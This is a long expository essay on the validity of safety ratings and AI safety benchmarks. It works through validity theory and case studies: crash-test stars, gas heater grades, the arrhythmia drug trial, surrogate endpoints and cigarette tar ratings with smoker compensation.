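# Do safety ratings and benchmarks measure the harms they target?

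## Safety ratings, harm models and validity

A safety rating is a published grade, number or pass mark that buyers, users or regulators use to judge how safe a product or an AI system is. Governments, insurers and testing laboratories have long rated cars, helmets, sunscreens and other goods. AI developers and researchers now publish similar figures for language models, mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In all these cases, somebody runs a standard procedure and somebody else reads the result as a statement about injury, illness or death.

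Whether that reading is sound is a question for validity theory, which psychologists developed for tests of intelligence, personality and schooling. Most of its vocabulary applies readily to safety. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) applied the principles of validity to any summary of consistent behaviour, including measures of objects and institutions.

### From a crash to a star rating

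The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rates new cars with one to five stars. For the frontal part of the rating, engineers run a car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies in the front seats. Instruments inside the dummies record what happens to the head, neck, chest and thighs. The readings are forces, accelerations and distances, and none of them is an injury. To get from one to the other the engineers use risk curves, which give the probability of serious injury at each level of a reading and which researchers fitted to earlier impact experiments. They then combine the body regions. If the injuries are independent of one another, the probability of at least one serious injury is

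P = 1 − (1 − P_head)(1 − P_neck)(1 − P_chest)(1 − P_thigh).

With invented values of 2, 3, 4 and 1 percent, P is about 9.7 percent. A car gets five stars if its risk is roughly 10 percent or less, so this one would get five.

In the last step, a buyer goes well beyond what the tests measured when she concludes that her family is less likely to die in a five-star car than in the four-star one next to it. The agency warns buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles of similar weight, because the barrier test resembles a collision between two vehicles of the same weight. The occupants of a light five-star car can still fare badly in a collision with a heavy four-star one.

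A car's safety rating, from the crash-dummy measurements to the stars buyers see, depends on a harm model, which is an account of who gets hurt, by what sequence of events, how often and how badly. Each such sequence is called a harm pathway. In the pathway behind the frontal star rating, a car stops suddenly and the resulting loads on the body injure a belted adult in a front seat. Cars also harm people through many other pathways, such as rollovers, fires and collisions with pedestrians, and a frontal barrier test is relevant to few of them.

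A construct is the attribute that testers want to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it for psychology as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in their test performance. For the star rating, the construct is something like protection of the occupants in a crash. A proxy is a quantity that testers measure in place of the harm because the harm is hard to measure. For example, chest compression in a dummy is a proxy for broken ribs and a torn aorta. Safety engineers have to use such proxies because they may not crash cars with people inside.

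AI evaluation has the same steps. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, describe a tester who counts the harmful answers that a language model gives to high-stakes medical questions. The count is a measurement, and reading it as the model's safety in a clinical setting is an evaluation. That evaluation can easily lead to the claim that the model is trustworthy or ready for deployment. Salaudeen and colleagues accept such a claim only to the extent that the count captures the range of possible harms and fits the relevant medical standards. They also point out that the matter has legal consequences. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk, and developers of those models have heavier duties.

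### A repeatable test of the wrong thing

A test is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same score, whether or not the score means what people take it to mean. Reliability is the easiest property of a test to check and the easiest to mistake for validity.

Suppose a laboratory grades gas room heaters by the temperature of the casing after an hour. Three models reach 50, 65 and 80 °C, and ten repeat runs give the same temperatures to the degree, so the laboratory grades them A, B and C. If heaters hurt people mainly by burning toddlers who touch them, the grades rank the models correctly. But suppose investigators find that most of the people killed by heaters were adults poisoned by carbon monoxide in their sleep, and that the thick shroud that keeps the coolest model's casing cool also starves its burner of air, so it emits the most carbon monoxide. The temperature measurements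 would still be accurate and repeatable, but the grade A heater would be the most dangerous of the three.

More repetitions would not have exposed the error. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that without valid measures, even psychological results that replicate are uninformative. Cronbach and Meehl held that high stability can count for or against a test, depending on the theory of the construct. For example, if a heater's burner soots up with age and gives off more carbon monoxide each winter, a safety test that always scores a new heater and a ten-year-old one alike is missing that increase.

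### The kinds of validity

*Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) starts from the standards of the main American professional bodies for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. For safety ratings, construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and some can support that reading when others don't.

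Content validity is the degree to which the test items cover what the construct includes. Cronbach and Meehl write that the tester establishes it by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. A crash programme made up only of frontal impacts would have poor content validity for "protection in a crash", since people also die in side impacts and rollovers. Data from the frontal test cannot reveal this gap, so one has to examine the universe of items, which for a safety test means examining the harm model.

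Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an independently measured outcome. For cars, the obvious study would compare star ratings with driver deaths per registered vehicle in later years. Psychologists call this predictive validity when the outcome comes after the test, and concurrent validity when the two come at about the same time. In this type of study, the content of the test hardly matters. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something he does care about. But the criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient as "rigid" turns out to depend on the patient's having straightened a desk blotter. Death records can be flawed too. If a coroner records a carbon monoxide death as heart failure, the records become a less reliable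 criterion for heater tests.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, if a model's refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests it declines) measures harmlessness, then skilled human testers using their own methods should have the most trouble getting harmful output from models with high refusal rates. The methods need to be independent, because refusal rates on two lists of requests by the same writer will agree for reasons unrelated to harm.

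Discriminant validity is the degree to which a score is distinct from measures of other constructs. A harmlessness score that correlates with a model's mathematics score may largely measure general ability. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate this roughly. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share, so that share lies between 36 and 84 percent. By the same arithmetic, if harmlessness scores correlated at 0.90 with general ability, at most 19 percent of their reliable variance could reflect harmlessness.

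That figure is correct only if the words "by definition excludes" are. A more capable model may actually be safer because it better understands what a user wants, in which case some of the shared variance belongs to the construct. Messick called deciding what counts as irrelevant a "tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a legitimate part of a test of "mathematical power". Statistics alone cannot settle such cases, because the answer depends on what the testers mean by the construct.

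### What validity belongs to

Cronbach and Meehl started from that dependence on theory. They asked what to do when no single outcome is good enough to serve as the criterion. Their answer was that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that tie it to other constructs and, somewhere, to things one can observe. An interpretation of a test gains support when predictions from this network come true. They imagined a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. That correlation alone only supports using X to predict sweating. Someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety should also find that it correlates with ratings of tenseness and with other anxiety scales, and that it does not correlate with social class or career aims. Correlations with class or career aims would suggest that X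 measures academic aspiration instead.

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the network or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl argue that an investigator who changes the network redefines the construct, and so needs new data to support the new interpretation. A harm model is such a network. The heater laboratory's first network tied "safe heater" to casing temperature and burns, while the revised one ties it to combustion, ventilation and poisoning. On this view, the evidence behind the old grades, however good, concerned a different construct with the same name. Users who hold different networks also cannot share a validation, because evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince another that it does not. Two regulatory agencies that disagree about how heaters kill will therefore disagree about the grade, even if both read the data correctly.

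Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this approach had the wrong emphasis. In their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. They argued that research on validity should therefore study how the attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

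Under the causal condition, the heater test was always valid for casing temperature, which exists and affects the thermometer. It was never valid for the risk of poisoning, because carbon monoxide has no way to affect the thermometer. The investigation changed only what people knew. The causal condition also guards against relying on correlation alone. Suppose that for some years cheap heaters had been both hot and leaky. Casing temperature would then have predicted deaths quite well, and a laboratory satisfied with that correlation would have trusted the test until a manufacturer fitted a shroud. A laboratory that had asked how a leak could alter the reading would have doubted the test from the start.

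The existence condition is harder to apply. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, which means roughly that the unobserved attributes in our theories really exist. Hardly anyone objects to assuming this about temperature. It is less clear for "safety", because the danger of a heater depends on the room, the windows and the habits of the people asleep in it. Safety may be a real disposition of the heater under stated conditions, or it may be a convenient word for several unrelated risks, in which case no single score could be valid for it by this definition.

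Messick had taken nearly the opposite view. He treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations of a score and the actions based on it, and he included content and criterion evidence under construct validity. He named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow, such as a heater test that leaves out combustion. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something unrelated to the construct affects the scores, as when the shroud earns a heater a better grade without making it safer.

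Messick also included consequences, which is the most disputed part of his account. If families sleep with the windows shut because they trust a grade A, that is evidence about the grade. But he treated harm as a measurement problem only when it came from one of the two threats. If an accurate grade raised the price of safe heaters until poor households could not afford them, the harm would come from a valid score, and he would have left it to social policy. He called validity "an evolving property" because meaning and use both change. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, had already described it as a matter of degree that new findings can strengthen or contradict. On this account, a revised harm model can lower a rating's validity even if the test has not changed. Borsboom and colleagues' definition does not allow this, because under their conditions the new finding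 only reveals what was already true.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, moved the question from the test to the claim. What one validates, for Kane, is a proposed interpretation and use of the scores, and the way to do it is to write out every inference between the test response and the final decision, together with its assumptions, and then to see which of them hold. For the heaters the argument might run as follows:

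1. The reading of 50 °C is typical of this model's casing in normal use.
2. A cooler casing causes fewer burns.
3. A heater that causes fewer burns causes less serious injury overall.
4. A buyer who wants to avoid serious injury should therefore choose grade A.

The carbon monoxide finding invalidates the third step and therefore the fourth. The first two still hold, consistent with Kane's point that rejecting a use of a score need not invalidate the underlying interpretation. But good evidence for the first two steps does not validate the advice to the buyer. Kane adds that ambitious claims are more useful than modest ones but need more support, and that new understanding may change an interpretation and therefore the evidence it needs. The laboratory could keep using its thermometer and relabel the grade "cool to the touch". Kane does not object to scores defined purely by the measuring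 procedure, provided that they carry no unexamined theoretical claim, but the word "safe" on a heater's label is a theoretical claim.

Kane's method looks the most useful of the four for a rating whose harm model has changed, because it shows which step of the argument has failed. It still needs Borsboom and colleagues' causal question, because a written argument is no better than the reasons for each step, and a coincidental correlation can be mistaken for one. Salaudeen and colleagues take a similar approach to AI benchmarks. They treat the kinds of validity separately, ask for stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, and prefer narrowing an overly broad claim to discarding the test.

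Buyers still need guidance for the years between the discovery of a new harm pathway and the arrival of new data. Cronbach and Meehl gave test users in that position a rule. They put the burden of proof on the test, and said that clearly negative evidence from a proper study should serve as a "stop sign" until someone has reconciled the test with the construct. Until the evidence is available, a score may suggest what to investigate next but cannot justify a final decision.

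## How a changed harm model alters what a score certifies

Someone who buys the product with the better safety score usually assumes that a better score means less harm. That assumption has four premises:

1. The pathway in the test really does cause the harm.
2. That pathway accounts for a large share of the total harm.
3. The test reproduces the pathway as it happens in use.
4. Whatever improves the score leaves the other pathways no worse.

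For the gas heaters in the previous section, the first and third premises held. The carbon monoxide deaths showed that the other two were false. Burns were a minor part of the harm, contrary to the second premise, and the shroud that improved the grade also increased the poisoning, contrary to the fourth.

### Harm as a sum over pathways

A formula shows how the premises fit together. Over a year, say, the expected harm from a product is

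expected harm = Σ (exposure × failure probability × severity),

where the sum runs over all the harm pathways. Exposure is how often people meet the conditions in which the pathway could hurt them, failure probability is how often the product then fails to protect them, and severity is how bad the result is. A safety test typically estimates one failure probability. The harm model has to supply the rest, including the list of pathways.

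In an invented example, a laboratory tests products A and B on pathway 1, the only one it knows about. Investigators later discover pathway 2.

| | Exposures | Severity | A fails | B fails | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 20 | 100 |
| Pathway 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 5% | 1% | 500 | 100 |
| Total | | | | | 520 | 200 |

A does a fifth as much harm as B through pathway 1 alone, but 2.6 times as much through both pathways combined. The ranking reverses although no test result has changed, and A still fails 2 percent of the time on pathway 1.

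Whether the ranking reverses depends on numbers the original test could not have produced. Each exposure to pathway 2 causes 0.08 more units of harm with A than with B, and A's lead on pathway 1 is 80 units, so B becomes the safer product once pathway 2 has more than 1,000 exposures. A label can also mislead when the ranking stays the same. If both products failed 5 percent of the time on pathway 2, total harm would be 520 units with A and 600 with B, so a buyer who had read that A was five times safer would get a 13 percent reduction in harm.

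*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this formula to language models. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05 percent of the real conversations and sexual ones 5.93 percent. The formula gives about 1 answered self-harm request per 100,000 queries and about 900 answered sexual ones. (The paper prints 120 for the latter, which does not follow from its own formula.) A 13-point gap in refusal rates thus corresponds to an 800-fold difference in how often the model gives the unwanted answer. The calculation leaves out severity, which could easily reverse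 the order, since encouraging a suicide is far worse than writing an explicit story.

### Five routes to a wrong label

Harm models change for different reasons, and the reason determines which premise fails and which old scores need correcting.

Sometimes researchers change which injury they are most concerned about. Early football helmet standards aimed mainly to prevent skull fractures and other severe head injuries, but concern later shifted to concussion. This shift doesn't change the probability that a helmet will fail to prevent a fracture, but the probability for concussion has to be estimated separately.

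In other cases the injury stays the same, but the testers left out one of the ways it happens. For example, a sunscreen's sun protection factor mainly measures protection against sunburn, so it leaves out much of the damage from longer-wave ultraviolet light.

The behaviour of users and manufacturers can also make the probability of failure in use differ from the probability in the test, and then the third premise fails. Smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes, for example, can draw harder on them. Such a change in users' behaviour, which offsets the protection a rated product gives in the test, is called compensation. Manufacturers can also tune a product to the test conditions.

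A remedy can itself cause harm. Furniture makers who added flame retardants to foam so that it would pass a flammability test also brought those chemicals into people's homes. The fourth premise fails here because the step that lowers the probability of one failure raises the probability of another. The added harm may have been almost absent from that type of product until makers adopted the remedy to pass the test.

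Lastly, the product or its use may change after the test. A developer who gives a chat model the tools to send email and run code turns it into an AI agent, which adds pathways to harm that a test of its chat answers does not cover. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes how a company can miss such a shift when it uses automated scores to decide which changes to an AI product to release. If the company releases high-scoring changes without a live experiment, it stops collecting data on how those changes affect users. The link between score and outcome can then weaken while the experiments it still runs look the same as before. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random sample of the high-scoring changes.

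An investigator who finds an unexpected injury may not be able to tell whether the testers omitted a pathway or the product's use changed. If the testers omitted a pathway, the label was misleading from the start and every old grade is suspect. If the use changed, the old grades were sound for the old use, and only people who bought the product after the change need a warning.

### Noise, leaked items, saturation and Goodhart's law

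Scores also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the harm model. Noise is the scatter between repeat runs, and testers can reduce it with more runs or test items, but this does not reduce bias. Many AI evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers. Schultzberg points out that if this judge treats the old and new versions of a product differently, extra items only make the biased estimate more precise.

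When test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it has already seen. The score then overstates performance even on the pathway that the test covers, and testers need new questions. If a benchmark is saturated, meaning that nearly all models score near the top, testers need harder questions to distinguish between them.

In all these cases, the testers can fix the test without changing their harm model. In the invented example, product A would still do more harm than product B even if their scores were free of noise, came from conditions that neither manufacturer had seen in advance, and were well below the maximum.

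Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is closer to the present subject. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Under Campbell's similar law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, people are more tempted to corrupt an indicator the more weight it carries in decisions. Yu and colleagues cite both laws when they warn that fixed metrics such as refusal rates encourage gaming. Goodhart's law covers manufacturers who tune products to a test and remedies that people adopt to improve a score. It does not cover smokers, who draw harder to get nicotine, not to affect the rating. It also does not cover an omitted pathway, because A would be more dangerous than B even if neither manufacturer had ever heard of the test.

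### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In a well-documented medical case, investigators measured both the proxy and the deaths. Many heart attack survivors develop ventricular premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that ventricular arrhythmia is associated with almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts a plausible mechanism, in which extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, where the heart quivers and stops pumping. A drug that suppressed the beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

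The US Food and Drug Administration approved three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no follow-up trial had shown whether fewer arrhythmias meant fewer deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was meant to find out. It began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Every patient first tried the drugs openly while a portable recorder counted the beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and that one of the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in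 1,727 of them, or 75 percent. The investigators randomised only those 1,727 to active drug or placebo, so everyone in the drug groups had already passed the proxy test.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Moricizine later proved harmful as well.

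A rating agency that graded heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have rated encainide and flecainide highly, and its measurements would have been correct. The trial did not establish how the drugs killed people. Fleming and DeMets say they can only speculate about the reasons for such failures, even in retrospect, but they offer four possible explanations, which correspond fairly well to the four premises. The proxy may lie outside the causal pathway of the disease. The treatment may act on only one of several pathways. The proxy may not reflect what the treatment does. Finally, the treatment may have effects that are independent of the disease, which they consider the most important possibility.

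Older cholesterol treatments show how such an effect can cancel a real benefit. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of 50 trials in which diets, drugs and hormones lowered cholesterol by 10 percent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, as the harm model predicted, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total mortality by 1 percent. A later trial of simvastatin, a different kind of drug from most of these, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total mortality by 30 percent. A doctor who looked only at cholesterol would have seen improvement in both cases.

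### Prentice's conditions for a valid substitute

Medical researchers call a proxy for the outcome that matters to patients a surrogate endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), published the year the trial stopped, the biostatistician Ross Prentice required that a test of "no difference between the treatments" on the surrogate also be a valid test of "no difference" in the true outcome.

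To make this usable he wrote it in terms of rates. Let x be the treatment, S(t) the history of the proxy up to time t, and λ(t) the rate at which patients suffer the true outcome at that time. The main condition is

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t)).

Prentice requires that two patients with the same proxy history face the same risk, whichever treatment they get. This excludes any treatment that also affects the outcome through what he calls "pathways that bypass" the proxy. The proxy must also carry information about the outcome, so the risk given the proxy history, λ(t | S(t)), must differ from the overall risk, λ(t). Finally, the treatment's effect on the proxy must change the average risk. Otherwise, a treatment could shift the proxy in ways that raise some patients' risk and lower others' by exactly the same amount.

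The arrhythmia drugs violated the main condition. Patients with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death, and the drugs reduced the extra beats. If the beats had captured the drugs' full effect on the risk of death, treated patients should have died less often than untreated patients. For product ratings, the condition is that two products with the same score must do the same harm. In the invented example, a product C that fails 2 percent of the time on pathway 1, like A, and 1 percent of the time on pathway 2, like B, would do a total harm of 120. A has the same score as C but does more than four times as much harm.

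Prentice's definition applies only to the treatments being compared. In his example, blood pressure readings might substitute for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a score that ranked last decade's products correctly may not rank a new design correctly. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding proxies that meet his conditions, and cited a large prevention trial in which better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits had not brought the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. A later guideline for trial reports, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls his criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". One difficulty is that checking a proxy directly requires data on both the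 proxy and the outcome under the treatments in question, and researchers who have those data have little need for the proxy.

The usual solution is to study many past treatments of the same kind and ask whether those that improved the proxy more also improved the outcome more. This differs from asking whether patients with better proxy values do better. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, give the example of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that act through the immune system. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. But across 24 trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proxies usually predict how individual patients will do, but more rarely predict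 how a treatment will affect the outcome.

Some proxies do pass, such as blood pressure, which DeMets and colleagues accept as a validated substitute in trials of drugs for high blood pressure. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets trusted it only for low-dose diuretics and warned that it could mislead in trials of newer drugs. Even now, the validation holds only for particular classes of drug and may not extend to a new class.

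Schultzberg applies the same approach to AI products, treating each product change as a trial. He proves that Prentice's main condition can hold within every change even when the score gives no information about which changes help users. This can happen, for instance, if a higher score goes with a better outcome for some changes and a worse one for others. He also analysed 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy and found a weak relation between score and outcome, although both were measured precisely. His decision rule sent all 183 to a live test. The outcomes were not injuries, so the result is limited evidence about safety scores in particular, but it shows that measuring both score and outcome precisely cannot make up for a weak link between them.

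### Narrow ratings with narrow claims

A defender of ratings may object that no test has to cover every pathway to harm. A heater grade would be accurate if it were relabelled "cool to the touch", and some parents would want that information. Much of the criticism above does not apply to a rating that claims only what its test measures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a narrow claim can gain from a benchmark on which a model gave no harmful answer at all. Suppose the model either gives harmful answers at a rate p or is safer and gives them at half that rate. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds that it is the riskier kind change by the factor

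[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If p is 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, cuts the odds of the riskier possibility to about a fourteenth of what they were. If p is 0.1 percent, the odds fall only to 0.77 of their earlier value, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would still give the riskier one a probability of about 44 percent. A clean result can therefore support a claim about common failures, but it is almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur also requires that the prompts represent those in real use and that passing reflect more than familiarity with the test items. A larger sample of the same prompts doesn't ensure that either requirement is met.

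Readers may also apply a claim more broadly than its authors did. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the arrhythmia drugs only for severe cases, and DeMets and colleagues describe the drugs' mass use after heart attacks as off-label, meaning outside the approved purpose. Readers can overextend findings of harm too. The trial's investigators advised against the two drugs for patients with few or no symptoms after a heart attack, and said they did not know whether the result applied to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that physicians then applied it to several other heart conditions without direct evidence. For AI benchmarks, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) recommends stating which actors, targets, model versions and populations a safety claim covers, which at least makes it easier to see when someone extends the claim beyond them.

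A reader who takes a narrow claim exactly as written may still be unable to act on it. "A fails less often than B on pathway 1" is true throughout the invented example. An engineer at B's manufacturer can use it to improve the product, but a buyer who chooses A on that basis to avoid injury ends up with 520 units of expected harm instead of 200. The buyer needs to know what the rating leaves out. Flecainide's current US labelling gives doctors that kind of information. The American College of Cardiology's *Flecainide (Tambocor) Considerations for Use* lists control of heart rhythm in atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, as the approved use, alongside a boxed warning of increased mortality in patients with non-life-threatening ventricular arrhythmias.

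Fleming and DeMets accept proxies in early trials, where researchers want to know whether a drug is biologically active and promising enough to justify a large trial. They reject them in the definitive trial, except in the rare cases where a proxy has been rigorously validated. Developers could similarly use a safety benchmark to choose which systems to study further before anyone tells the public that those systems are safe.

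## Cigarette tar ratings, 1966 to 2008

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices advertising, told cigarette companies that they could advertise the tar and nicotine in their brands if a particular machine test supported the figures. It withdrew that guidance in 2008. The Commission claimed only that the test showed how much tar and nicotine a machine drew from each brand under fixed conditions, not how much a smoker inhaled or how dangerous the brand was. Officials hoped that smokers would use the numbers to choose less harmful cigarettes, and many smokers used them for that purpose. The case is therefore a good test of how far limiting a claim protects the people who rely on it.

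### The Cambridge Filter Method

In the 1950s companies advertised tar figures from whatever tests they liked. *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, by Peeler, a member of the Commission's staff, describes the resulting "tar derby" of claims that no consumer could compare, which ended when the industry agreed in 1960 to stop advertising tar and nicotine. In 1964 the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 1966 the US Public Health Service said the evidence strongly suggested that smoke with less tar and nicotine would do less harm, so telling smokers which brands had less now looked like a public health measure.

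The Commission therefore lifted the ban in March 1966, provided that companies kept records of tests by the Cambridge Filter Method and did not claim or imply any reduction in health hazards. As the Commission later described the method in the Federal Register (2008), a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette is smoked down to a set length. A filter pad catches the particles in the smoke, and the laboratory weighs them and subtracts the water and nicotine to get the weight of the tar. Many other countries use a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that differs only in the length of the butt.

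The Commission opened its own laboratory in 1967. It acknowledged that "no two human smokers smoke in the same way" and that no machine could copy them, but it wanted a uniform procedure for comparing brands. In 1978 it explained that someone who smoked a 10 mg cigarette would take in half as much tar as from a 20 mg one, "providing he smoked the same way".

Kane's method of writing out the inferences shows that getting from the rating to the advice "choose a low-tar brand" requires assuming that a brand with a lower rating delivers less tar when smoked the same way, that people do smoke low-tar and high-tar brands the same way, and that less tar means less disease. The second assumption, which the Commission had stated only as a proviso, turned out to be false.

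### Why smokers draw harder on low-tar cigarettes

Benowitz (2001), in *Compensatory Smoking of Low-Yield Cigarettes*, calls the cigarette a drug delivery system for nicotine. Addicted smokers adjust their smoking to keep their nicotine intake similar from day to day. When researchers acidified smokers' urine, which makes the body excrete nicotine faster, the smokers smoked more. When researchers supplied nicotine through a vein or a skin patch, the smokers took in less from their cigarettes.

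*Puff volume increases when low-nicotine cigarettes are smoked* (Herning, Jones and colleagues, 1981) reports another experiment, in which people smoked cigarettes that differed in nicotine but not in tar, carbon monoxide, taste or draw. The smokers took the same number of puffs at the same intervals, but they took larger puffs when the cigarette delivered less nicotine than their usual brand. Since only the nicotine differed, it must have caused the change. Smokers can also puff more often, inhale more deeply or light more cigarettes, while the machine draws 35 millilitres a minute from every brand.

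Filter ventilation made this compensation much easier. In the late 1960s manufacturers began to put small holes in the filter, so that each puff draws in air that dilutes the smoke and lowers the machine's reading. Smokers can undo the dilution by covering the holes with their lips or fingers, often without noticing the holes are there. Benowitz estimates that smokers who puff harder and block the holes can raise their intake from a cigarette to several times the machine's reading.

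Ventilation spread after officials had chosen the test. Filters and more porous paper had already cut the average US tar rating from about 37 mg in 1950 to 22 mg in 1967. Ventilation and expanded tobacco then helped bring it down to about 13 mg by 1990. According to Federal Trade Commission testimony (2007), 2 percent of cigarettes had a rating of 15 mg or less in 1968, compared with more than 83.5 percent of those sold in 2007. The companies marketed these brands as "low tar" or "light", terms that no government agency had defined.

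Benowitz gives a formula for the extent of compensation, C. Researchers measure a marker of intake in the body, usually cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, before and after a smoker changes brand:

C = 1 − [log(marker₂) − log(marker₁)] / [log(yield₂) − log(yield₁)].

C is 0 if the marker falls in proportion to the machine yield and 1 if it does not fall at all. In his example, smokers switched from cigarettes with 1.0 mg of nicotine to ones with 0.4 mg, and their average blood cotinine fell from 252 to about 189 nanograms per millilitre. The 60 percent cut in the rating reduced intake by only 25 percent, so C was about 0.69.

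Rearranging the formula gives

intake₂ / intake₁ = (yield₂ / yield₁)^(1 − C).

When C is 0.69, and assuming that tar intake follows nicotine intake, a smoker who switches from a 15 mg brand to a 5 mg brand still takes in about 71 percent as much tar as before, compared with the 33 percent expected based on the ratings. When C is 1, tar intake does not fall.

Smokers compensate more the lower a brand's rating, so brands differ less in the tar smokers draw from them than in their ratings. This does more damage than a constant error would, because the only purpose the Commission had given for the test was to compare brands. If everybody drew twice as much tar as the machine from every brand, the ratings would all be too low but would still compare brands correctly.

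### One brand under two machine tests

Canada requires a second, more intensive test alongside the standard one. The machine takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked, or 110 millilitres a minute compared with 35 in the standard test. *Cigarette Yields and Human Exposure* (2006), a University of Waterloo study, used both tests on 17 regular Canadian brands and one low-yield brand, Matinee Extra Mild. The machine also repeated puffs that the researchers had recorded from real smokers, with half of the filter covered.

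| Tar per cigarette | Standard test | Canadian intensive test | Recorded human puffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular brands, average | 12.2 mg | 30.6 mg | 24.7 mg |
| Matinee Extra Mild | 4.9 mg | 22.9 mg | 16.6 mg |
| Reduction with Matinee | 60% | 25% | 33% |

The regular brands produced 2.5 times as much tar under the intensive test as under the standard one, while Matinee produced 4.7 times as much. Part of both increases came from more smoke. Matinee's tar rose further because the intensive test blocked the ventilation holes, which had kept its rating low by diluting the smoke. The most popular regular brands had little ventilation to block.

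The recorded puffs came from 51 people who smoked through a portable measuring device for several weeks. On their usual brands, they took 53-millilitre puffs about every 33 seconds and drew about 600 millilitres of smoke from each cigarette, roughly twice as much as the standard machine. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to smoke Matinee for a week, and these smokers drew about 800 millilitres per cigarette. The device made the filter awkward to hold, which may have kept smokers from covering the holes and so exaggerated the increase.

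A better machine setting would not have been enough for the Commission, because people smoke different brands differently. The Canadian test, like the standard one, smokes every brand in the same way. Across brands, nicotine yields from the two tests correlated at 0.75 because both kept the puffs fixed, while standard yields and yields from recorded human puffs correlated at −0.08.

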